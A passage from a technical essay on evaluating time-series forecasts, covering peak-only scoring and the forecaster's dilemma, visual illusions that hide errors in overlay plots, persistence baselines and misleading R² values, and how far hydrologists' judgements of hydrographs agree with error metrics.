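Electricity companies care most about the hours when demand might overload their equipment, so two studies from 2026 also scored those hours separately. Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast the load on 200 German feeders up to four days ahead. They counted a moment as a peak if the average load over an hour exceeded 40% of the feeder's maximum. Chronos-2, the best model, had a typical MAE of 3.839 kW overall, 7.304 kW during consumption peaks, and 8.786 kW when solar panels were sending a lot of power back into the grid. These errors are somewhat lower than they would be in practice because the models received weather data that would not have been available four days ahead. Without weather and other outside data, the overall MAE was 4.813 kW.

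In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) made day-ahead forecasts for a full year. They divided demand by the 99th percentile of the previous 14 days and counted scaled values of at least 0.8 as high demand. The table gives the MAE of three methods on British data.

| Where | Forecast | All readings | High demand | Other readings |
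|---|---|---|---|---|
| 387 substations | Average of last 7 days | 0.074 | 0.117 | 0.068 |
| | LightGBM | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.074 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| 485 feeders | Average of last 7 days | 0.091 | 0.199 | 0.082 |
| | LightGBM | 0.115 | 0.173 | 0.110 |
| | Chronos-2 | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.091 |

On the feeders, a plain average of the last seven days had the lowest error overall but the highest during high demand, when accuracy mattered most. Someone choosing by overall error would have picked it over Chronos-2, whose error was 3% higher overall but 31% lower at the peaks.

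But a score computed only at the peaks, like a MAPE that skips the zeros, doesn't penalize false alarms. A constant forecast of 10 is perfect on the two spikes in the twenty readings, even though its RMSE over all twenty is 9.49, three times that of a constant forecast of zero.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem and showed that it can also make an ideal forecast look bad. In their simulation, each value is a predictable part (variance 1/3) plus noise (variance 2/3). The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the long-run average of zero, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. The table shows each forecaster's MSE over all 10,000 values and over roughly the highest 5%.

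| Forecaster | All values | Highest values only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist wins on the highest values because picking out those values afterwards picks out the times when the noise was positive. When the true value is 3, the predictable part is on average only 1, and the rest is noise. The perfect forecast is therefore about 2 too low, although no better forecast was possible in advance. The effect fades when the predictable part is large compared with the noise.

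The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best model over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the quarters with the lowest growth. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting someone to ask whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a well-calibrated forecast will usually look too low if people check it only on days like that.

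Some of the rise in Chronos-2's error from 3.839 to 7.304 kW may therefore come from the choice of moments, which would affect an ideal forecast too. The problem is more serious for the comparison with the seven-day average. Chronos-2 predicts many quantiles, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the 65% or 70% quantile as its point forecast instead of the median. They chose this higher quantile partly for its low error during high demand, but made no similar upward adjustment to the seven-day average. They considered only quantiles that were also competitive overall, which rules out anything as extreme as always forecasting a peak. But the 31% advantage on feeders still combines better forecasting with deliberately higher forecasts, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Raising the seven-day average by a fixed percentage, chosen on the same validation data, would have made the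 comparison fairer.

### Scores that emphasize peaks and count false alarms

Lerch and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to include every case, even when only the extremes matter. Kaas and colleagues do this with a second set of scores, which treat the forecast as a series of warnings. Precision is the share of forecast peak moments that really were peaks, and recall is the share of real peak moments that the forecast caught. The F1 score combines them:

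F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their example of one day, 29 quarter-hours were peaks and the forecast flagged 20, of which 12 were right. This gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.41 and an F1 score of 0.49. The constant forecast of 10 on the twenty readings has a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 score of only 0.18.

Chronos-2 had the best F1 score for predicting consumption peaks, 0.75. A simple average of the same weekday over the last four weeks scored 0.69, although its overall MAE was 38% higher. When Kaas and colleagues issued warnings from the 95% quantile instead of the point forecast, every model caught more peaks but gave more false alarms, and the best F1 score fell to 0.67. A grid operator might still prefer the higher quantile, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight and an overload can cost far more than a false alarm.

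Warnings also depend on the threshold the evaluator chooses. The forecast with half-height spikes, which had an RMSE of only 1.58, would catch both events at a threshold of 4 and neither at a threshold of 6. F1 still has a double penalty, since a warning one step late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Averaging over an hour, as Kaas and colleagues do, reduces this penalty for peaks that last several readings.

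For probabilistic forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend threshold-weighted scores. The threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(x) inside the integral:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

In the simplest version, the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The score then ignores how well the forecast distinguishes between low values. It is still computed at every time step, so a forecast that gives too much probability to high values scores worse whenever the reading stays low. The next table shows this score for the twenty readings, with a threshold of 5, beside the ordinary CRPS for only the two spikes.

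| Forecast | CRPS, spikes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain of 10 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| Always certain of 0 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| Always a 10% chance of 10 | 8.10 | 0.45 |
| A 50% chance of 10 at times 5, 6, 13 and 14, otherwise certain of 0 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

Scoring only the spikes ranks the constant forecast of 10 first. Under the threshold-weighted score, that forecast comes last and the one with some information about the timing comes first. Threshold weighting also restored the perfect forecaster to first place in Lerch and colleagues' simulation.

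Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for point forecasts. Applying the formula to a point forecast amounts to raising every forecast and reading below 5 to 5, then taking the MAE. But this rewards forecasting the median, so the all-zero forecast is again hard to beat on a mostly-zero series.

Threshold weighting also doesn't make up for scarce data. In the simulations, tests based on weighted scores were not consistently better than those based on ordinary scores at identifying the superior forecast. With a very high threshold, they could even favour the wrong one. If no reading in the test period exceeds the threshold, the best score goes to whichever forecast gave high values the least probability, even if it badly underestimates the risk. With only two spikes in twenty readings, one more spike could completely change any of these scores.

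## How people misjudge the gap between two curves

On a plot that overlays the predicted and true curves, the error at each time is the vertical distance between them. People tend to see something closer to the shortest distance between the curves, which is much smaller where the curves are steep.

### Why errors look smaller on a slope

Suppose that over part of a chart both curves are straight lines with the same slope s, meaning that they rise s centimetres on the page for each centimetre across. Let v be the vertical gap between them. The shortest gap runs at right angles to the lines. If the lines make an angle θ with the horizontal, the shortest gap is v cos θ, and because tan θ = s,

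shortest gap = v / √(1 + s²)

| Slope on the page | Angle | Shortest gap when the vertical gap is 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 10 mm |
| 1 | 45° | 7.1 mm |
| 3 | 72° | 3.2 mm |
| 10 | 84° | 1.0 mm |

Where the curves have a slope of 10 on the page, an error 1 cm tall can look like 1 mm. Curves are flat at the top of a peak, so an error there looks its full size. If a forecast is too low by the same amount throughout a steep-sided peak, it seems to miss the top but almost touch the true curve on both sides.

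A curve's slope on the page depends on the chart's proportions as well as on the data. Suppose a temperature rises by 5 degrees an hour and the forecast is always 5 degrees too low. If the chart uses 1 cm per hour and 1 cm per 5 degrees, the lines have a slope of 1 and the shortest distance between them is 7.1 mm. Squeezing the time axis to 1 mm per hour raises the slope to 10 and shrinks that distance to 1 mm. The RMSE is 5 degrees in both charts.

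Making the squeezed chart twice as tall increases the vertical gap to 2 cm and the slope to 20, but the shortest gap between the curves is still 1 mm. The shortest gap can never exceed the horizontal gap, which here is one hour, or 1 mm. This is one reason a forecast that trails the truth by a single step can look accurate.

*Common Angle Plots as Perception-True Visualizations of Categorical Associations* (Hofmann and Vendettuoli, 2013) shows how much a chart's proportions can matter, using a chart of who survived the Titanic. Sloping bands connect each class of passenger, and the crew, to the survivors, and the horizontal width of a band gives the number of people. With one set of proportions, about twice as many third-class passengers as crew seem to have survived, while with another the numbers look equal. In fact, 178 third-class passengers and 212 crew survived. Only one of 16 people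 asked to rank the four groups by number of survivors got the order right. When the bands were redrawn so that each had a section at the same angle, 13 of 18 people did. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

### Cleveland and McGill's examples

The statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill described the problem with curves in the 1980s. Their famous experiments, reported in *Graphical Perception* (1984), tested bar charts and pie charts rather than curves. In one experiment, 51 people estimated what percentage one bar or segment was of another. Their errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths as when they compared positions along a common scale. In an overlay plot, readers judge position to read either curve's value, but to read the error they must judge the length of the gap between the curves, which has no fixed baseline.

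Cleveland and McGill ran no experiment on curves because they thought a few examples made the case. They drew nine pairs of curves that seem to get closer together from left to right, although the vertical differences change quite differently. They explained this by saying that the brain "wants to judge minimum distance".

They also used a chart that William Playfair published in 1786, of England's trade with the East Indies. Imports and exports both rose steeply around 1760, and the gap between them rose sharply and then fell. Readers hardly notice this on Playfair's chart, but it is obvious when the difference is plotted on its own. *Graphical Perception and Graphical Methods for Analyzing Scientific Data* (Cleveland and McGill, 1985) gives another example, in which the gap between two curves seems to widen until the middle of the chart and then narrow, although it doesn't.

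Readers can confirm from these examples that the effect exists, but the examples don't measure it, and they were chosen to be striking.

### Measuring the sine illusion

Psychologists call a version of this effect the sine illusion. Day and Stecher described it in 1991, using short vertical lines of equal length spaced along a sine wave. The lines at the peaks and troughs look longer than those on the steep parts.

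Vanderplas and Hofmann (2015), in *Signs of the Sine Illusion*, measured the illusion by asking people to correct it. If people see only the shortest gap, lines on a slope should look equal to the others once they are longer by a factor of √(1 + s²). Vanderplas and Hofmann let people apply any fraction w of this correction:

corrected length = (1 − w) × original length + w × original length × √(1 + s²)

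Participants came from Reddit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They pressed plus and minus buttons until the lines looked equal, without seeing the value of w. Each person completed twelve trials, six with this correction and six with another that stretched the horizontal axis instead. The starting values of w varied. After cleaning, the data included 1,210 trials from 125 people.

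People who started with no correction typically stopped at w = 0.14, and those who started with the full correction came down to 0.67. Both groups should have ended near 0 if the illusion didn't exist, and near 1 if people saw only the shortest gap. The results for the horizontal correction were similar, at 0.10 and 0.62. So the illusion is real, but the formula overstates it. On a 45° slope, w values of 0.14 and 0.67 imply that a vertical gap of 1 cm looks like 7.8 to 9.4 mm, while the formula gives 7.1 mm. If the same values held at a slope of 10, the gap would look like 1.4 to 4.4 mm rather than the formula's 1 mm.

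The two stopping points were also far apart, so people accepted quite different pictures as showing equal lines. One weakness is that Vanderplas and Hofmann dropped 592 trials in which the participant didn't press a button. Some of these participants may have been inattentive, but others may have thought the lines already looked equal.

Vanderplas and Hofmann found the same effect in a plot of US petrol prices from 1995 to 2014. The spread between prices on the same day roughly doubled over the period, but the steep rises and falls hide this. The spread looks small during the price collapse of late 2008, although it was larger in October than in the months before. A reader could just as easily overlook a forecast's errors during a collapse, when those errors may matter most.

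### Which of two gaps is larger?

*Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts* (Knittel, Awuah and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to reading an overlay plot. Each chart showed two companies' revenues as a red and a blue line, with two times marked. Participants chose the time at which the gap was larger. Both lines were steeper at one of the times, and half of the charts were mirrored so that the steeper part wasn't always on the same side. The team recruited 62 people on Mechanical Turk, 31 of whom finished, and collected 50,777 valid responses.

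| Chart | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain lines | 66.5% |
| Dotted lines | 61.2% |
| Plain lines with gridlines | 72.1% |

People correctly identified the larger gap 89% of the time when it was on the shallower part, where the illusion favoured the right answer, and 61% of the time when it was on the steeper part. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison probably understates the illusion, because the larger gap was always a third larger than the other in the shallower-part trials, but between 25% and 100% larger in the steeper-part trials. Judging by the size of the difference alone, most of the steeper-part trials should have been easier. On plain charts, people did worse than guessing in these trials when the smaller gap was more than about 70% of the larger one.

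Gridlines helped slightly more when a vertical line passed through each marked time (73.5% correct) than when the lines fell elsewhere (70.9%). But they reduced accuracy when the illusion favoured the right answer. Knittel and colleagues suspect that the gridlines made people second-guess a correct impression. The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the illusion misleads, and in this experiment it misled in most trials.

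The accuracy figures leave out 7,457 trials in which the gaps were equal. These could have been the clearest test, because any preference for the shallower part would have been bias. People chose the earlier time in 46.6% of them, but this is weak evidence of which part they preferred if the steeper part came first on the mirrored charts.

### Disagreement about the cause

Knittel and colleagues also tested two explanations of people's answers. In one, people judge the distance at right angles to the lower line. In the other, they judge the distance at right angles to a line halfway between the two curves' directions. The answers predicted by the second explanation were closer to the ones people gave. When a forecast runs parallel to the truth, the two distances are the same, so the distinction hardly matters.

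Day and Stecher had a different explanation. They thought people compromise between a line's vertical length and the overall size of the figure around it, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They also suggested that people read the wave as a road over hills, seen at an angle. A compromise would explain why Vanderplas and Hofmann's participants wanted only part of the correction. The vision scientist Michael Bach similarly reports in *Sine Illusion*, his online demonstration, that about half of the available correction looks right to him. He adds that his laboratory has often misjudged small features on steep parts of brain recordings.

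Studies of scatterplots also suggest that people don't rely on vertical distances. People tend to draw a straight line through scattered points more steeply than the line that minimizes squared vertical errors. *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* repeated a 1981 study and found this tendency most clearly with noisy data. Dehaene (2025), in *The perception of graphics*, proposes that people treat the cloud of points as an object and find its long axis, which is the line that minimizes perpendicular distances to the points.

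Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Validation by Eye*, came closest to asking people to judge a model. They showed 46 people scatterplots with a line already drawn and asked whether it was too steep, too flat or about right. Another 64 people set the slope themselves with a slider. People shown a line accepted only about 60% of those close enough to the best fit to be statistically acceptable, and about 35% of those more than three times as far off as the acceptable limit. They were especially likely to accept lines that were too steep, and accepted even the steepest more than half the time. Those who set the slope themselves were generally more accurate, which suggests that people readily accept a line that is already on the chart.

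In a second experiment, Braun and colleagues added vertical lines from each point to the model. This reduced the bias towards steep lines but didn't make people more accurate overall. In *Lollipops Help Align Visual and Statistical Fit Estimates in Scatterplots*, Reimann, Ram and Gaschler (2023) found that similar lines did help people judge the fit on the steep part of curved models. In an earlier experiment with 62 people, described in *Visual Model Fit Estimation in Scatterplots*, Reimann, Blech and colleagues found that people rated the fit as worse when the points scattered further from the model, but each further increase in scatter lowered the ratings by less. If the same is true of forecasts, a reader may have trouble telling a bad one from a much worse one.

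These results may not carry over to forecasts, because none of the experiments asked anyone to judge one. They tested whether people could equalize lines, compare two gaps or fit a line to scattered points. Someone looking at an overlay plot sees hundreds of gaps at once and may pay more attention to the height of the peaks than to any single gap. The experiments are good evidence that readers underestimate errors on steep parts of a curve, but they don't show how often this leads people to call a poor forecast accurate. Experts' ratings of whole plots are more direct evidence on that question.

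### Pixels, thick lines and tall spikes

Some errors are invisible on a chart however well people judge gaps. A year of hourly readings has 8,760 values. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels holds about nine of them, so a one-hour delay in the forecast shifts its curve by about a ninth of a pixel. Even a full day takes up less than three pixels. For a one-hour delay to be five pixels wide, the chart could cover only 200 hours, or just over eight days.

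When several readings share a column, the plotting program draws a vertical stroke from the lowest to the highest, so the reader sees the range of the nine values but not their order. Reversing the order of the forecasts within each column would barely change the plot but could greatly increase the RMSE. A smooth forecast that stays within the true curve's range can also disappear if the program draws the true curve on top of it, and readers may mistake this for a close match.

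Thick lines hide errors too. Suppose a chart is 500 pixels tall and covers values from 0 to 100, so each unit takes up five pixels. Two lines, each three pixels thick, touch or overlap unless their centres are more than three pixels apart, measured at right angles to the lines. Where the lines are flat, this hides errors of up to 0.6 units. Where they rise 10 pixels for every pixel across, it hides vertical errors of up to about 30 pixels, or 6 units. Readers can't see these errors even if they perceive the chart correctly, because there is no white space between the lines.

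The range of the vertical axis can hide even larger errors. Suppose a sensor normally reads between 0 and 10 but has one spike of 1,000. If the 500-pixel chart includes the spike, each pixel covers two units. An error of 5, which is half the sensor's normal range, is then only 2.5 pixels tall, less than the thickness of the line. A forecast that predicts the spike correctly and is off by 5 everywhere else would look almost perfect. Without the spike, the axis could run from 0 to 10, and the same error would be 250 pixels tall.

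An axis that starts at zero can have a similar effect on a series that never goes near zero. If the axis runs from 0 to 300 kelvins, room temperatures between 293 and 299 kelvins use only 10 of the 500 pixels. A very narrow axis exaggerates errors instead. If it covers a tenth of a degree, an error of 0.05 degrees spans half the chart's height, and a forecast accurate enough for almost any purpose looks poor.

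## Forecasts that follow the curve one step late

With a rolling origin, a one-step persistence forecast always plots as the true curve shifted one step to the right, as in the hourly temperature example. With a horizon of h steps, the shift is h steps. Every peak has exactly the right height, and every wobble appears in the right order. The only error is the delay, which is easy to overlook where the curves are steep.

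How large the errors are depends on how much the series changes in one step. If its variance σ² is steady and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values, then

MSE of persistence = E(yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Dividing the mean squared error of persistence by the variance of the series and subtracting the result from 1 gives an R² of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive readings. For a smooth daily cycle with hourly readings, ρ is 0.966 and R² is 0.93. With readings every five minutes, R² rises to 0.9995. The forecasting method is the same, and its errors are smaller only because the series changes less between readings.

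### When the better-looking forecast is worse

Hewamalage and colleagues plotted persistence forecasts on a monthly series with a yearly season. With a rolling origin, the forecast curve looked very appealing, but its RMSE was 31.23, compared with 29.93 for an exponential smoothing model. A 4% difference on one series is little evidence about the two methods in general. But someone who chose the forecast that seemed to match the true curve most closely could easily have chosen persistence, which doesn't model the seasons. Persistence had an RMSE of 37.10 from a fixed origin, where its forecast is a flat line.

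Their next example was a random walk, with all forecasts made from a fixed origin for the following 60 steps.

| Forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.04 |
| Random forest | 3.18 |
| ARIMA | 6.44 |
| Support vector machine | 17.88 |
| Neural network | 35.22 |

The persistence forecast is again a flat line. On a random walk no forecast is better on average, even though the line looks wrong because nobody expects the next 60 values to be identical. A practitioner who rejected it as unrealistic could have ended up with an RMSE more than eleven times as high.

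A rolling origin can make the same kinds of model look equally good. On another random walk, Hewamalage and colleagues trained three models to forecast changes and gave them the new true value at each step. All four forecast curves behaved very similarly, with RMSEs of 1.01 for the random forest, 1.00 for the support vector machine, 0.98 for the neural network and 0.96 for persistence.

### Why a trained model learns to copy

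A model can beat persistence if the past contains information about the next change. But on a slowly changing series, copying the last value already removes nearly all the squared error, so training can remove little more.

*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou, 2026) used 2,000 daily values of an index whose consecutive values have a correlation of 0.998. By the formula above, copying the last value gives an MSE of 0.4% of the variance. The best linear forecast from the last value alone multiplies that value's distance from the mean by ρ, which gives an MSE of σ²(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.998, this is just 0.1% lower than the MSE of copying.

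Verma and colleagues tuned how many past values their neural network received, and the best setting was one. The network learned to return almost exactly the value it was given. Its MAE was 0.216, against 0.213 for persistence, and both had an R² of about 0.987. When they instead trained a network on daily returns (each day's proportional change), with 60 past values as input, it forecast a nearly flat line at zero, which again amounts to persistence.

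More inputs don't necessarily help. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their inputs included market volatility, interest rates, unemployment and consumer sentiment. They tested five linear models and 24 versions of two kinds of recurrent neural network, which process a sequence one step at a time. One kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra components for retaining older information. They trained each network version 30 times and tested it on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025.

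| Forecast | Average RMSE (index points) |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 |
| Best linear model | 54.63 |

None of the 29 models beat persistence on average. The networks may not be worse than persistence, since a significance test on combined forecasts from ten networks of each of the best two types found no clear difference. Sitaula and Opitz plotted the forecasts of five leading models, and all five curves track the index closely. But the plots would look much the same if the networks had learned nothing beyond the last closing price.

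Large pretrained models have the same difficulty with prices. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested five of them, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on futures contracts that track two US share indexes, with forecasts 5 to 120 minutes ahead. The correlation between forecast and actual prices was at least 0.9996 for every model, but persistence, which forecasts no change, scored at least as high. When Upadhyay compared errors on returns, none of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat persistence.

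Upadhyay also checked that the models could find a pattern if there was one. In artificial data where each minute's move had an 80% chance of continuing in the same direction, most of their five-minute forecasts had errors 2% to 5% lower than persistence's. So the test could detect skill when the pattern was strong, but it can't rule out a much weaker pattern in real prices.

### R² on a random walk

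On a random walk whose steps have variance σ², each error of a one-step persistence forecast equals the step the walk takes, so the squared errors over n steps add up to nσ² on average.

For R², we also need the true values' squared distances from their mean, which we can rewrite in terms of pairs of values:

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − yⱼ)², summing over every pair once on the right

Two values k steps apart differ by k independent steps, so their squared difference averages kσ². There are n − k such pairs, and the expected total is

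(σ²/n) Σ k(n − k) = σ²(n² − 1)/6

The ratio of the two averages gives

R² ≈ 1 − 6n/(n² − 1) ≈ 1 − 6/n

On a random walk, a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, has an R² of about 0.94 for 100 steps and 0.994 for 1,000, although every change is unpredictable. The size of the steps doesn't affect R². R² rises with the number of steps only because a longer walk varies more widely around its mean, while the forecast is still off by one step.

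About half of random walks have an R² below 1 − 8.4/n, but roughly 19 in 20 walks of 1,000 steps have an R² above 0.97. The S&P 500 behaves much like these walks. For 966 days, the formula gives an R² of 0.994, and squaring the correlation that Sitaula and Opitz report for persistence gives 0.995.

*How (not) to use Machine Learning for time series forecasting* (Flovik, 2019) shows how convincing such a result can look. Flovik trained an LSTM on 250 days of a simulated random walk, presented as a stock index, and forecast the days that followed. The predicted curve followed the true one closely, with an R² of 0.89. But the forecasts matched the true values best when shifted by one day, and a model trained to forecast the daily changes failed.

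The same forecasts can have a very high or very low R² depending on whether it is computed on levels or changes. Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction* fits a model that predicts the S&P 500 from its value a month earlier, using data from 1953 to 2013, and gets an R² of 0.997. Rewriting the model to predict the monthly change gives identical predictions and errors, but an R² near zero. For the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds, the R² is 0.992 for levels and 0.136 for changes. Past rates therefore helped a little in explaining the next change, which can't be seen from the R² for levels.

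A curve can have a high R² even if it doesn't follow the data. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that a straight line fitted to a trendless random walk has an R² of around 0.44, however long the walk is. The line isn't a forecast, because it is fitted to the whole walk afterwards, but it can easily persuade someone that the series has a trend worth extending.

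### A published share-price forecast

In the 2025 conference paper *LSTM-Based Time Series Prediction Model*, Yu trained an LSTM on Apple's closing share prices from 2010 to September 2021 and tested it on prices up to August 2024. The RMSE was $5.21 and the R² was 0.94. Yu describes the predicted and actual curves as "almost the same" and concludes that LSTMs forecast share prices with "outstanding accuracy and stability".

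The paper does not compare the network with persistence. The test period has about 735 trading days, and on a random walk of that length persistence would typically have an R² of about 0.99. The network's R² of 0.94 is therefore not evidence of skill, and the network may be less accurate than persistence.

The results for daily returns give a better estimate of the RMSE of persistence. The RMSE for returns was 0.01825 and the R² was −0.1, so the returns had a standard deviation of about 0.01825/√1.1, or 1.74%. The error of persistence is each day's price change, so its RMSE would be about 1.74% of the share price. For that to equal the network's RMSE of 5.21 dollars, the shares would have had to trade at around 300 dollars, but they never reached 240 during the test period. Even allowing for rounding, the RMSE of persistence must have been below about 4.30 dollars. If the network was forecasting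 one day ahead, its skill relative to persistence was about −0.5 or worse.

The negative R² for returns means the network did worse than a constant forecast of the test period's average return. It predicted the direction correctly on 52.51% of days, which Yu calls slightly better than chance. Guessing by coin toss on each of the 735 days would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Always predicting a rise might have done as well, because the price rose over the period.

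Yu's explanation is that the network captures long-term trends but struggles with rapid fluctuations. The simpler explanation is that the price chart looks good because each price is close to the one before. For forecasts one day ahead, predicting the price and predicting the daily change are the same task. Today's price is known, so subtracting it from a forecast of tomorrow's price gives a forecast of the change, with the same error in dollars. If the price forecasts were any better than persistence, they would also contain useful forecasts of the daily changes.

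### Choosing what to show

A plot usually shows only part of an evaluation. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* uses "cherry-picking" for both random and deliberate selection of a few datasets, since either can give an unrepresentative result. The series and time period chosen for a figure can be unrepresentative in the same way.

Suppose a model forecasts each value of a random walk as the previous value plus random noise a tenth as large as a typical step. This model is slightly worse than persistence, and its RMSE over 1,000 steps would be lower than persistence's only about 6% of the time. Over 50 steps, however, its RMSE would be lower about 36% of the time. If the 1,000 steps are divided into 20 windows of 50, the model should beat persistence in about seven of them, and any of those seven would make a persuasive figure.

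Authors can also choose which training run to report. Sitaula and Opitz trained their single-layer plain recurrent networks 180 times in all. Every version had an average RMSE above 56, but the best single run scored 52.99, compared with 53.16 for persistence. Reporting only that run would have made the networks look slightly more accurate than persistence, although they were less accurate on average.

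The "true" curve in a plot may itself be a smoothed version of the real data. Sitaula and Opitz criticize studies that smooth the price series before testing forecasts against it. They estimate that this practice, combined with reporting only the best run, can reduce an RMSE of about 55 points to about 34. A plot against the smoothed prices would also look better, because it leaves out the fluctuations that the model failed to predict.

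The horizon matters at least as much as the window, because a model's curve can't drift far from the true one if the model receives the true price after every one-day forecast. If the model had to use its own forecasts as inputs, its errors could build up. Yu doesn't state the horizon or whether the network received true prices during the test period, so a reader can't tell how hard the task was.

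A caption can settle most of this by stating the forecast horizon, what data the model received during the plotted window, and how the author chose that window. Choosing the window before seeing any forecasts prevents deliberate selection, but the forecasts may still be unusually accurate in a single window by chance.

### How to detect a late copy

The most useful check is to score a persistence forecast on the same test data, with the same forecast origins and horizon. If the model's RMSE is no lower than that of persistence, its resemblance to the true curve is not evidence of skill.

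Another check is to look at changes instead of levels. The evaluator doesn't have to retrain the model, because subtracting the last known value from each forecast gives the change that it implies:

forecast change = ŷₜ₊ₕ − yₜ

true change = yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ

Subtracting the last known value from both the forecast and the true value leaves the errors and the RMSE unchanged, but that value no longer contributes to the R² or to the look of the plot. A forecast that only repeats the last known value then appears as a flat line at zero.

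The baseline for changes should also be zero. Verma and colleagues instead compared their network's returns with a forecast that repeats the previous day's return. The network's MAE was 0.00218, 30% lower than this baseline's 0.00310. But if returns are unpredictable, repeating the last one adds yesterday's noise to today's, which makes the typical error about √2 times as large as always forecasting zero would. The ratio of the two MAEs is 1.42, almost exactly √2, so always forecasting zero would have shown the same apparent advantage.

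The evaluator can also look for the delay directly by comparing each forecast with the true value k steps earlier:

RMSE(k) = √((1/n) Σ (yₜ₋ₖ − ŷₜ)²)

The curves match best at the shift k with the lowest RMSE. In the hourly temperature example, the rolling forecast has an RMSE of 2.68 degrees at k = 0 and exactly zero at k = 1. A forecast that copies the latest observed value h steps ahead matches perfectly at k = h.

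A forecast can match best at a late shift and still be useful. Suppose the next change is m + e, where the model correctly predicts m and nobody can predict e. The forecast then differs from the next true value by e and from the last known value by m. If m varies less than e, the forecast is closer to the old value, so it looks late. Its skill relative to persistence is

skill = Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(e))

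The forecast therefore matches the value at the correct time better than the last known value only when the skill exceeds 0.5. A model with an MSE 30% lower than that of persistence could be very valuable, but it would fail a test that required the best match to be at zero shift.

*Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta, 2020) describes an LSTM with this problem. It forecast the Dst index, which measures disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and changes sharply during geomagnetic storms. Its inputs were the previous six hours of index values and solar wind measurements. Six hours ahead, its RMSE was 9.57 nanotesla, against 11.86 for persistence, a skill of 0.35. But in plots of three storms, the forecasts were late by about as many hours as the horizon. For example, a storm's sudden onset appeared five hours late in forecasts made five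 hours ahead.

To measure the delay over the whole test set, they used dynamic time warping to pair forecast values with true values from the same time or earlier. In the six-hour forecasts, 40% of the pairs were six hours apart and only 8% were from the same time. For persistence, 98% were six hours apart.

The team then trained the network to forecast the index's hourly changes. The correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.63 one hour ahead, 0.39 two hours ahead and 0.17 six hours ahead. The six-hour figure covers only the change during the sixth hour, which is harder to predict than the total change over six hours, so it is consistent with the skill of 0.35.

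Laperre and colleagues conclude that the original network "effectively fails in its objective", even though it had learned something from the solar wind. That is fair if the objective is to warn people, because a warning that arrives with the storm is too late. But at a skill of 0.35, even a forecast with real information could be expected to match the observed curve best at a late shift. Pulling each persistence forecast towards the mean would give a skill of about 0.10 without any solar wind data, because index values six hours apart have a correlation of about 0.80. The rest of the skill probably comes from the solar wind data and the way the index recovers after a storm, which may help forecast the recovery but not warn of the onset.

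## How far expert judgement of plots agrees with metrics

Two surveys asked hydrologists to judge a complete set of predictions, which none of the perception experiments did. They often check a model by plotting its simulated river flow over the observed flow on a hydrograph, a chart of flow over time. According to *Rate my Hydrograph*, by Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, one of the first things hydrologists ask about a new model is "show me some hydrographs!"

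Expert judgement of these plots should count in choosing a model if experts see something that metrics miss. If they see only what the metrics already measure, with some noise, computing the metrics is quicker.

### 150 hydrologists and 60 criteria

For the master's thesis *Evaluation of hydrological models* (2011), Crochemore designed an online survey that 150 hydrologists from 20 countries completed. It had 40 plots, half of high flows and half of low flows, each showing the observed flow and simulations by two models. For each plot, the experts chose the better simulation or called the two equivalent, then rated the better one on a seven-step scale from "very poor" to "very good". Crochemore also scored the simulations by 60 numerical criteria.

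The experts often disagreed. The median pair scored 57% agreement in their choices between the two models, where 100% means identical answers. One expert rated more than 30 of the 40 simulations "poor". Agreement also varied from plot to plot. In the team's final analysis, from 2015, 147 of the 150 experts chose the same model on one plot, while on another the votes split almost evenly among the two models and "equivalent".

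The table shows how often four of the criteria gave the same answer as the experts.

| Criterion | High flows | Low flows |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 59.5% | 41.9% |
| MAE | 59.2% | 47.0% |
| Elastic-band distance | 58.9% | 51.4% |
| Median percentage error | 50.6% | 62.0% |

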